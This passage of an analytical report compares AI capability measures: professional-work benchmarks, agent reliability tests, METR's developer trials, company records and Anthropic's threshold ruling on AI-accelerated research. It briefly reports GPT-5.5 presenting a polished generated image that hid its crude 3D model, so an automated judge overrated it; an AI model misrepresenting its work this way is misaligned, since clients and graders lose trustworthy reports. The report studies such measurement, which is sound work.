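Partial credit raises the same problem outside software. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI values, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

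### Preferred to a person's work, or accepted by a client

Two benchmarks of professional work give very different impressions of the same models. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly office work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Experts in each occupation compare an AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. Its graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's work.

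| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' question | Which of these two pieces of work is better? | Is the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it? |
| What the score counts | Comparisons that the AI wins or ties | Projects on which the AI meets the standard |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 6.25% (July 2026) |

Both scores can be correct, because a preference between two pieces of work doesn't show whether either is acceptable. Suppose an AI and a professional each draft the same 100 market reports. On 60, both drafts contain an error that would make a client send the report back, but the AI's draft is better written. On the other 40, the professional's draft is always acceptable, while the AI's is acceptable on only 10, and is better than the professional's on those 10. The AI wins 70% of the comparisons, yet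 a client would accept only 10% of its reports. Conversely, if both drafts are always acceptable but the professional's is always slightly better, the AI wins no comparisons, yet a client would accept all its reports.

The gap between 84.9% and 6.25% probably has more to do with the tasks than with the wording of the question, because the Remote Labor Index also compares the AI's work with a professional's. A report is mostly text, which models write well, whereas an architecture project might require a measured floor plan, a 3D model and realistic images that all show the same room. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the average project took 28.9 hours of human work and the median 11.5. In the failed projects it analysed, 45.6% of the AI's submissions were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. Some had corrupt files or inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape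 between views.

An accountant choosing an AI to draft reports should therefore pay more attention to GDPval, and an animation studio to the Remote Labor Index. But a win rate can't simply replace the success rate in the break-even formula. The accountant would also need to know how many drafts are usable and how bad the worst ones are.

#### How far the acceptance rate has risen

When the Remote Labor Index appeared in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to the required standard. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The leaderboard gives no error bars, but 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. That implies a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%, so the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be noise.

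Not all of the increase came from better models. The first agents could spend up to $30 on a project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its work until the second agent approved it or the money ran out. A buyer can copy this setup, so the 15.8% is a fair estimate of what the whole system can do, but a forecaster should not credit the entire increase to the model.

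Even after a sixfold improvement, the system is not good enough for many buyers. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 limit on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the average project cost $633 from a human freelancer. Someone would also have to check all the failures. The system would save money only for a buyer who could predict which projects it would complete, or who could get it to do them for much less than the limit. The benchmark excludes work that involves talking to clients, so a high score would not show that an AI could replace a freelancer.

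The models succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken a person longer. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore little help in predicting which of these projects an AI can do.

#### How much graders agree

Three people grade each project on the Remote Labor Index, and the majority decides. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between graders, but almost every project failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two graders who each rejected a random 95% of the projects would agree about 90% of the time. A better check would be how often graders agree on the projects that at least one of them accepted.

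Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. It set the judge's strictness so that its acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human graders' rate, about 3%. On newer models, the judge was much too generous:

| Model | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by the automated judge |
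|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one architecture project, for example, GPT-5.5 included an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator and did not show the crude 3D model it had built. To notice this, a judge would have to open and inspect the 3D model, and today's agents are weak at using such software. The automated judge still ranked the models almost exactly as people did, so it can show which model is better, but it can't establish whether a model's work is good enough.

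### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that runs errands without supervision has to succeed on every attempt. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do so on 100 everyday tasks based on common requests to AI assistants, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest can reach and afford. The agent has to find the answer among emails, calendars and other files, some out of date. The study made three attempts with every combination of 12 models, five scaffolds and three effort levels, except for one model and scaffold that were incompatible.

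GPT-6 Astra had the best average, but it succeeded all three times in fewer than half of cases:

| | GPT-6 Astra | If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| At least one success in three | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| Three successes in three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

The right-hand column shows what would happen if failures were random, but Astra's failures were concentrated on particular tasks. It always succeeded on about half of the tasks, always failed on a quarter, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

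Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. The best system solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times. Its scaffold included ready-made instructions for common chores. With this scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 89.4% of the tasks the instructions covered, compared with 55.9% for a plain agent working from screenshots. The scaffold gave no advantage on other tasks, so a company with unusual procedures should expect a lower success rate than the headline figure.

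A ShellBench run passes only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric, and most tasks have seven or eight criteria. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed only because they did not name the files that supported the choice, although the request had asked for them. A user who only wants a good restaurant would be happy with 98% of the answers, while one who has to justify an expense might accept 29%.

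More seriously, 9.9% of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion failed a safety criterion, for example by revealing a private calendar entry in a reply. Not all of these failures are dangerous, because some safety criteria also penalise an answer for leaving something out.

An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of the 100 tasks. When people checked a sample of its decisions on single criteria, they agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Small error rates add up because an answer must meet every criterion to pass. If the judge wrongly failed one criterion in 50, a perfect answer to a task with seven criteria would fail 13% of the time. When the judge marked the same 40 submissions several times, its verdict on six of them varied. Such inconsistency makes agents look less reliable than they are, because one wrong fail spoils a run of three successes.

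GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the systems being judged. It scored 61.4%, close behind Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%), so even a slight bias towards its own style could change the order of the top three. Cost is a better basis for choosing between them. Astra cost an estimated $1.10 per attempt and Sol $0.19, so 100 attempts with Astra would cost about $91 more and produce about one more success.

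### METR's trial with experienced developers

None of these studies measures whether people get more done when they have AI. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI, so that neither group of tasks should have been harder on average. It then compared how long the two groups took.

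Tasks took 19% longer on average when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, they had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

METR (2025) considered the most robust lesson to be that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI", not that AI slows developers down. This reading is sensible because the slowdown applies to particular tools and people, and its interval nearly reaches zero, whereas the developers' estimate after the trial was about 39 points from the measured result. An employer who decides whether AI is worthwhile by asking staff how much time it saves could be misled by the same error.

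The slowdown surprised many experts, including METR, because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The later review by maintainers helps explain it. If half of the solutions that pass the tests are not fit to merge, a developer has to find and fix their faults, and someone who knows the code well may write the change faster from scratch.

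The comparison group matters here too. METR's time horizons compare agents with skilled people who are new to the task, while this trial measured developers on their own projects. An agent could outperform a newcomer and still slow down an expert. The trial also doesn't show that AI would slow down a beginner, or an expert working on unfamiliar code.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026, together with a warning that they were unreliable:

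| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to social media posts that presented the second row as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

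The selection of developers and tasks was a bigger problem than the wide intervals. By late 2025, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20.

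Suppose a developer has five tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and five that take 20 hours each without it and two hours with it. AI reduces the total from 120 hours to 30, a saving of 75%. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this bias, because the developer chooses the tasks before they are assigned.

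Other factors made the problem worse. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept tedious work. Some did not finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the recorded times without AI are too short. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken, so their reported times could be too long or too short. Developers also sometimes did different work when they had AI, such as writing more documentation.

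METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Most of the known biases would have lowered the estimates, so the 2025 slowdown is not a reliable guide to the effect of current tools. But the trial can't show how large the speed-up was, and the tools it tested are now about a year old.

METR has considered several other designs, and each replaces one weakness with another. Higher pay and a shorter trial might persuade more people to accept work without AI, but a short trial would miss the long-term effects on a project. Researchers could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But more developers would probably decline, and the results would be less precise because some people are much faster than others. If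 developers' average times typically differed from the overall mean by 50%, a trial with 28 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, too wide to detect a 19% slowdown.

Researchers could also give everyone the same tasks, so that participants could no longer hold back the ones on which AI helps most. But the researchers would then be choosing the tasks, and developers would be working on unfamiliar code, so an employer would again have to judge how closely the test resembles the job.

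## Records from inside AI companies, and rulings that a threshold was crossed

AI companies' own records don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid the problem that undermined METR's second trial. They also cover real work, often with models that the public can't use yet. But staff mostly give AI the tasks they already trust it with, which makes success rates hard to interpret. The company also chooses what to count and publish, and outsiders can rarely check the results.

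### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published reports in September and November 2026 on how its researchers use coding agents. The tasks are whatever the researchers asked agents to do in their daily work. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the task lengths are estimates. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

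Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can greatly change the reported success rate. If 30 of every 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and 32 of the other 70 succeed, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI updated its method for November, so the two reports' figures don't form a single series.

The November report put success on two-to-four-hour tasks at 23% in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the successes as tasks that agents completed without human intervention. That standard is demanding, since in the September data people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

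Success varied widely between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
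| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

With a spread this wide, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. If 10% of tasks were monitoring and the rest were code for running models, the average would be about 30%. If monitoring grew to 40% of tasks, the average would be about 47%. OpenAI warns that part of its reported rise may come from changes in what staff delegate. The bias could also go the other way, because the September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could give each new model the same sample of old requests, in effect an internal benchmark.

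Researchers value the agents despite the failures. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. These were hypothetical choices, and METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge what AI does for them. But agents with a 46% success rate can be very useful to someone who runs several at once and can quickly discard the failures. More than two-thirds of the researchers had run at least four at the same time.

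OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human direction, so a system that succeeds unaided on 35% of tasks shorter than a day could meet it. An employer therefore couldn't use the definition to decide whether a system is good enough.

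Google DeepMind's records also show people and AI sharing the work. In October 2026, it reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person had still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The 88% could include both changes that needed one remark from an engineer and changes that an engineer mostly wrote, so it is not a failure rate. It does show that fully independent work by AI was still the exception.

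### Do these records refute the benchmark trends?

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) argues that benchmark charts are badly misleading about both current capabilities and future growth. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Using a rule of thumb that every five ECI points double this 80% time horizon, he estimates that METR's chart would predict roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

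The argument about growth depends heavily on the choice of 80%. We can fit a curve of METR's form to OpenAI's published success rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
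| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest task in the data. Even so, the October figure matches Naam's. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is fast, though slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's latest suite. The curve became flatter because the odds of success improved most on the longer tasks.

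The gap in level is harder to explain. On METR's new suite, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is 18 times the 50% horizon in the table. Part of the difference comes from how the two sources measure task length. METR times newcomers to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for such an expert, a tenfold correction would reduce the 18-fold gap to about twofold and Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold. A threefold correction would leave gaps of about sixfold and elevenfold.

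The success criteria don't match either. Unlike METR's clearly specified tasks, researchers' requests can be vague or even impossible, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such requests. For example, the invented agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. If 15% of requests were impossible regardless of length, its 80% horizon would fall to 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to 2 hours 48 minutes. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, and reports that other adjustments don't change the overall conclusions.

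The comparison also mixes models. METR tests one named model at a time, while OpenAI's monthly rates cover the agents its researchers were using. Naam's benchmark figures are also predictions from ECI scores, and an error of ten points would change them fourfold. However, the four-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, comes from METR's own tests and is 15 times Naam's OpenAI figure, so the gap doesn't depend entirely on those predictions.

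METR's researchers had already conceded much of this. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein warning that the measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 was extremely noisy. Naam also credits METR with understanding the gap between benchmarks and real work. A defender of the chart can fairly reply that it was never meant to predict how often an agent would satisfy a researcher at OpenAI.

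That reply defends METR's measurements but not forecasts that treat a 40-hour horizon as 40 hours of a researcher's job. Outside evidence supports Naam on this point. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested leading agents on the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who had written those papers supplied the questions, and they rejected both of the papers the agents produced. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them on the basis of poor data, and they left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but automatically scored tasks rarely test for such failures of judgment.

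So Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a research task people can hand to an AI without supervising it. But success on the longer tasks at OpenAI more than doubled in seven months, so the internal records don't show that the rapid growth is an illusion.

### How companies rule danger out, until they can't

AI companies also use such records to decide whether a model has become dangerous. Their safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, describe capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. Testing for these capabilities directly can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so companies often use proxies, which are easier tests that can rule out a danger but can't show that it exists.

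Once a model passes its proxy tests, the company can look for a harder one, add the safeguards as a precaution, or rely on looser evidence.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. These safeguards are for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They include stronger protection against theft of the model and restrictions aimed narrowly at such weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to for every earlier model. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon, but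 poor evidence that it could.

OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. It required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. OpenAI reported that, in the training work it analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers offset about 85% of that fall by using the freed capacity for other models. The precaution delayed work on Astra but wasted little computing power, and it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence when the downside is small.

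*wunan's shortform*, a page of forum comments, quotes a thread complaining that a model came close to saturating all of its developer's tests of AI research ability. The developer also reported that the model's heaviest users felt about twice as productive, and according to the thread, very little evidence ruled out a dramatic acceleration of AI research. wunan doubts the productivity figure because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If wunan is right, the survey is weak evidence, whether it is used to argue that a threshold was crossed or that it is still far off.

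Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had a related weakness. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. The conclusion may well have been true, but a company that has to rule out a danger needs evidence strong enough to do so.

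Companies can also change a threshold as models approach it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule. But he argues that companies should need a much stronger justification than they do now to change a rule in response to a pending event, because such commitments are meant to settle in advance what a company will do.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

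The most detailed outside look at a company's records concerns a threshold of this kind. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys, records of code changes and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models.

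METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, made without the newest unreleased models, was about 1.7. Including those models also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, which is the problem of unequal spacing again. METR tried different assumptions and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

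The estimate also depended on which models METR included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other companies. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. Naam likewise attributes much of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

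Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. They based this judgment partly on evidence they could not publish. The data came from inside the company, but the central measurement is still a set of benchmark scores, so it has the usual bias towards tasks with checkable answers.

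Other companies' records show less acceleration. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year in Epoch AI's data since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, though the periods overlap and the two indices may differ. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Anthropic may be using AI more effectively than its rivals, or its slow start may explain part of the difference.

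#### How much of it was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because companies also spend on staff and smaller experiments.

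Measures of individual productivity gave much higher figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Even an accurate poll would not measure the company's pace. If an experiment needs two days of coding and three days of computing, cutting the coding time to nothing makes the experiment only 1.7 times as fast. Many experiments also fail to produce anything useful, however quickly people set them up.

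Records of how much code a company produces need similarly careful interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that researchers therefore at least doubled their effective output, provided that a line of code is as valuable as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If AI writes longer code for the same purpose, the eightfold rise overstates the gain.

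#### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, but it could not say what that evidence was. METR also said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

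Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. The second reason is serious, since the report's main concern is that AI development may be speeding up dangerously. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Anthropic could reduce that reliance without publishing the details by letting a second group of evaluators see the same evidence and make its own estimate.

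### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible to attribute the speed-up to AI's role in research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

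People reached different conclusions about these conditions within a few months:

| Date in 2026 | Judgment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed it |
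| 6 November | Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, judges that Anthropic has crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider that Claude Mythos 5.2 has met it, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The August statement was more definite than the evidence behind it. Brinsa reports that the private version of the risk report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. A model can therefore cross an early warning threshold while posing little immediate danger.

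The last two rows can both be true. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic said it based its determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The words "observe or expect" in Cotra's summary allow this. Relying on expectations lets a company act before the danger arrives, which is sensible for a warning threshold, but it also makes the ruling hard to check, because outsiders can't see the models the company expects to build.

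The choice of baseline is also debatable. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress may have been slow for Anthropic and AI may already have contributed to research. If the fastest sustained rate before AI's help was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. "Overall" capabilities are also broader than the well-specified tasks that METR's estimate covers. If AI's judgment is improving more slowly than its programming, overall progress could fall short of a doubling even when the benchmark index shows one.

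The second condition could require AI to cause the whole doubling of progress, or only to be a plausible main cause of it. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is enough only under the second reading. Cotra's summary fits that reading better.

We can't tell from METR's numbers whether the true ratio is above or below two. If we treat the 1.5-to-2.8 interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the ratio is at least two is about 40%, before allowing for the choice of baseline or scale. Someone who wants proof that Anthropic has crossed the threshold could reasonably say that the public evidence is not yet sufficient. But if Anthropic has to rule the acceleration out, as it had to rule out the weapons danger in May 2025, a 40% chance is far too high, and its own private estimate in August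 was already too close to two. By that standard, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed in August, three months before it did.

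## How a forecaster should combine measurements that disagree or overlap

Anthropic recorded all the benchmark scores, staff polls and code counts that METR studied, so all three could be misleading in the same direction. Forecasters therefore need to count the independent sources behind their figures as well as the figures themselves.

### How much independent evidence there is

Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, found that the public records could not support the analysis, and audited them instead. The audit runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems. Costa chose systems that were important or had data the forecast needed, so the audit's percentages describe this sample, not the whole field.

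To predict capability from computing power, a forecaster needs systems for which both are known. In Costa's sample, 43 systems had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Nearly all of the 27 closed systems had a horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. A trend fitted to the seven would leave out the newest models, and it couldn't show whether the improvement came from more computing power or better algorithms.

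Most of the results also come from one source, METR's time horizon programme, which produced 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73.2%). Costa measures this concentration by squaring each source's share of the results, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total, which gives 1.85. The results are therefore as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 sources of equal size, although 16 sources contributed.

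This figure measures concentration, and there could be even fewer independent results than it suggests. The 52 METR results correspond to 26 systems with a 50% and an 80% horizon each, and both horizons come from the same fitted curve. No other programme has followed the same models for long enough to reveal errors specific to METR's programme. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its limitations made the audit possible.

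### Do two versions of a benchmark share a scale?

Long trends usually span several versions of a benchmark. To test whether METR's original suite and version 1.1 share a scale, Costa plotted the logarithm of the new horizon against the logarithm of the old one for the seven models in the audit that have horizons on both. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. A forecaster could then use that factor to convert old results to new ones, and growth rates would stay the same.

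The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A tenfold increase in horizon on the original suite therefore corresponds to about a 16-fold increase on version 1.1, with a range of 10.5-fold to 25-fold. Dividing the original suite's doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR reported for version 1.1. Someone who combined original-suite horizons for early models with version 1.1 horizons for recent ones would get a growth rate that matches neither version.

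The answer can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 on a logistic scale, which suggests a simple shift, but 1.312 in plain percentages. Because MMLU-Pro changed both the questions and the number of answer options, Costa treats the comparison as a stress test, not proof that the two tests measure the same thing.

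With six or seven shared models, testers can reliably detect only large differences, where the slope is about 25% or more away from 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference, they would need 23 shared models for the MMLU pair and 31 for the METR pair, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. A 10% difference matters because it would shift a five-year forecast by about six months. Testers would need fewer models if they chose ones whose scores were spread widely across the old scale.

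Costa's proposed remedies include running the same panel of open-weight models on every new version, because nobody can withdraw or quietly update a model that testers have already downloaded. If METR adopted such a panel, it would also produce horizons for models with known training compute, which the audit found to be scarce.

A revised benchmark has already helped move a prominent forecast. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It calls this milestone the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included the switch to version 1.1 of the benchmark, results from new models, a shorter estimated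 doubling time, and Kokotajlo's decision to lower the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That decision changed the threshold without adding evidence about how fast models were improving.

### Why overlapping measures count for less

When several measures share a source of error, averaging them cancels only part of that error. If *n* measures are equally accurate and each pair of them has errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of

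*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent measures. Five measures with *ρ* = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or 1.67. If each has a standard error of 10 points, the average has a standard error of 7.7 points, compared with 4.5 if the errors were independent. With *ρ* at 0.5, even a thousand measures are worth less than two. Adding a sixth measure of the same kind raises the total from 1.67 to 1.71, while adding one with independent errors raises it to about 2.67, if the forecaster weights the measures properly. It is therefore usually better to look for a new kind of evidence than for another similar benchmark.

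*ρ* is the correlation between the benchmarks' errors, not between their scores. Scores are correlated mainly because some models really are better than others. If models' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and each test adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, scores on any two tests will have a correlation of 0.8, even though their errors are uncorrelated. A forecaster who used 0.8 as *ρ* would count five such tests as only 1.2 independent measures.

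A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake of treating weakly correlated scores as independent evidence. Among models of nearly equal ability, scores on two tests may hardly correlate even if the same AI judge marks both and overrates certain answers. To estimate *ρ*, the correlation between the benchmarks' errors, a forecaster needs a trusted outcome, such as results in real use, to check whether the benchmarks overrate the same systems. If there are too few systems for that, a range for *ρ* reflects the uncertainty better than a single value. Five measures are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones if *ρ* is 0.2, and about 1.2 if it is 0.8.

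Shared errors matter less in comparisons between models, because they partly cancel. METR says this makes its error bars for such comparisons a bit smaller than those for single models.

### A worked example

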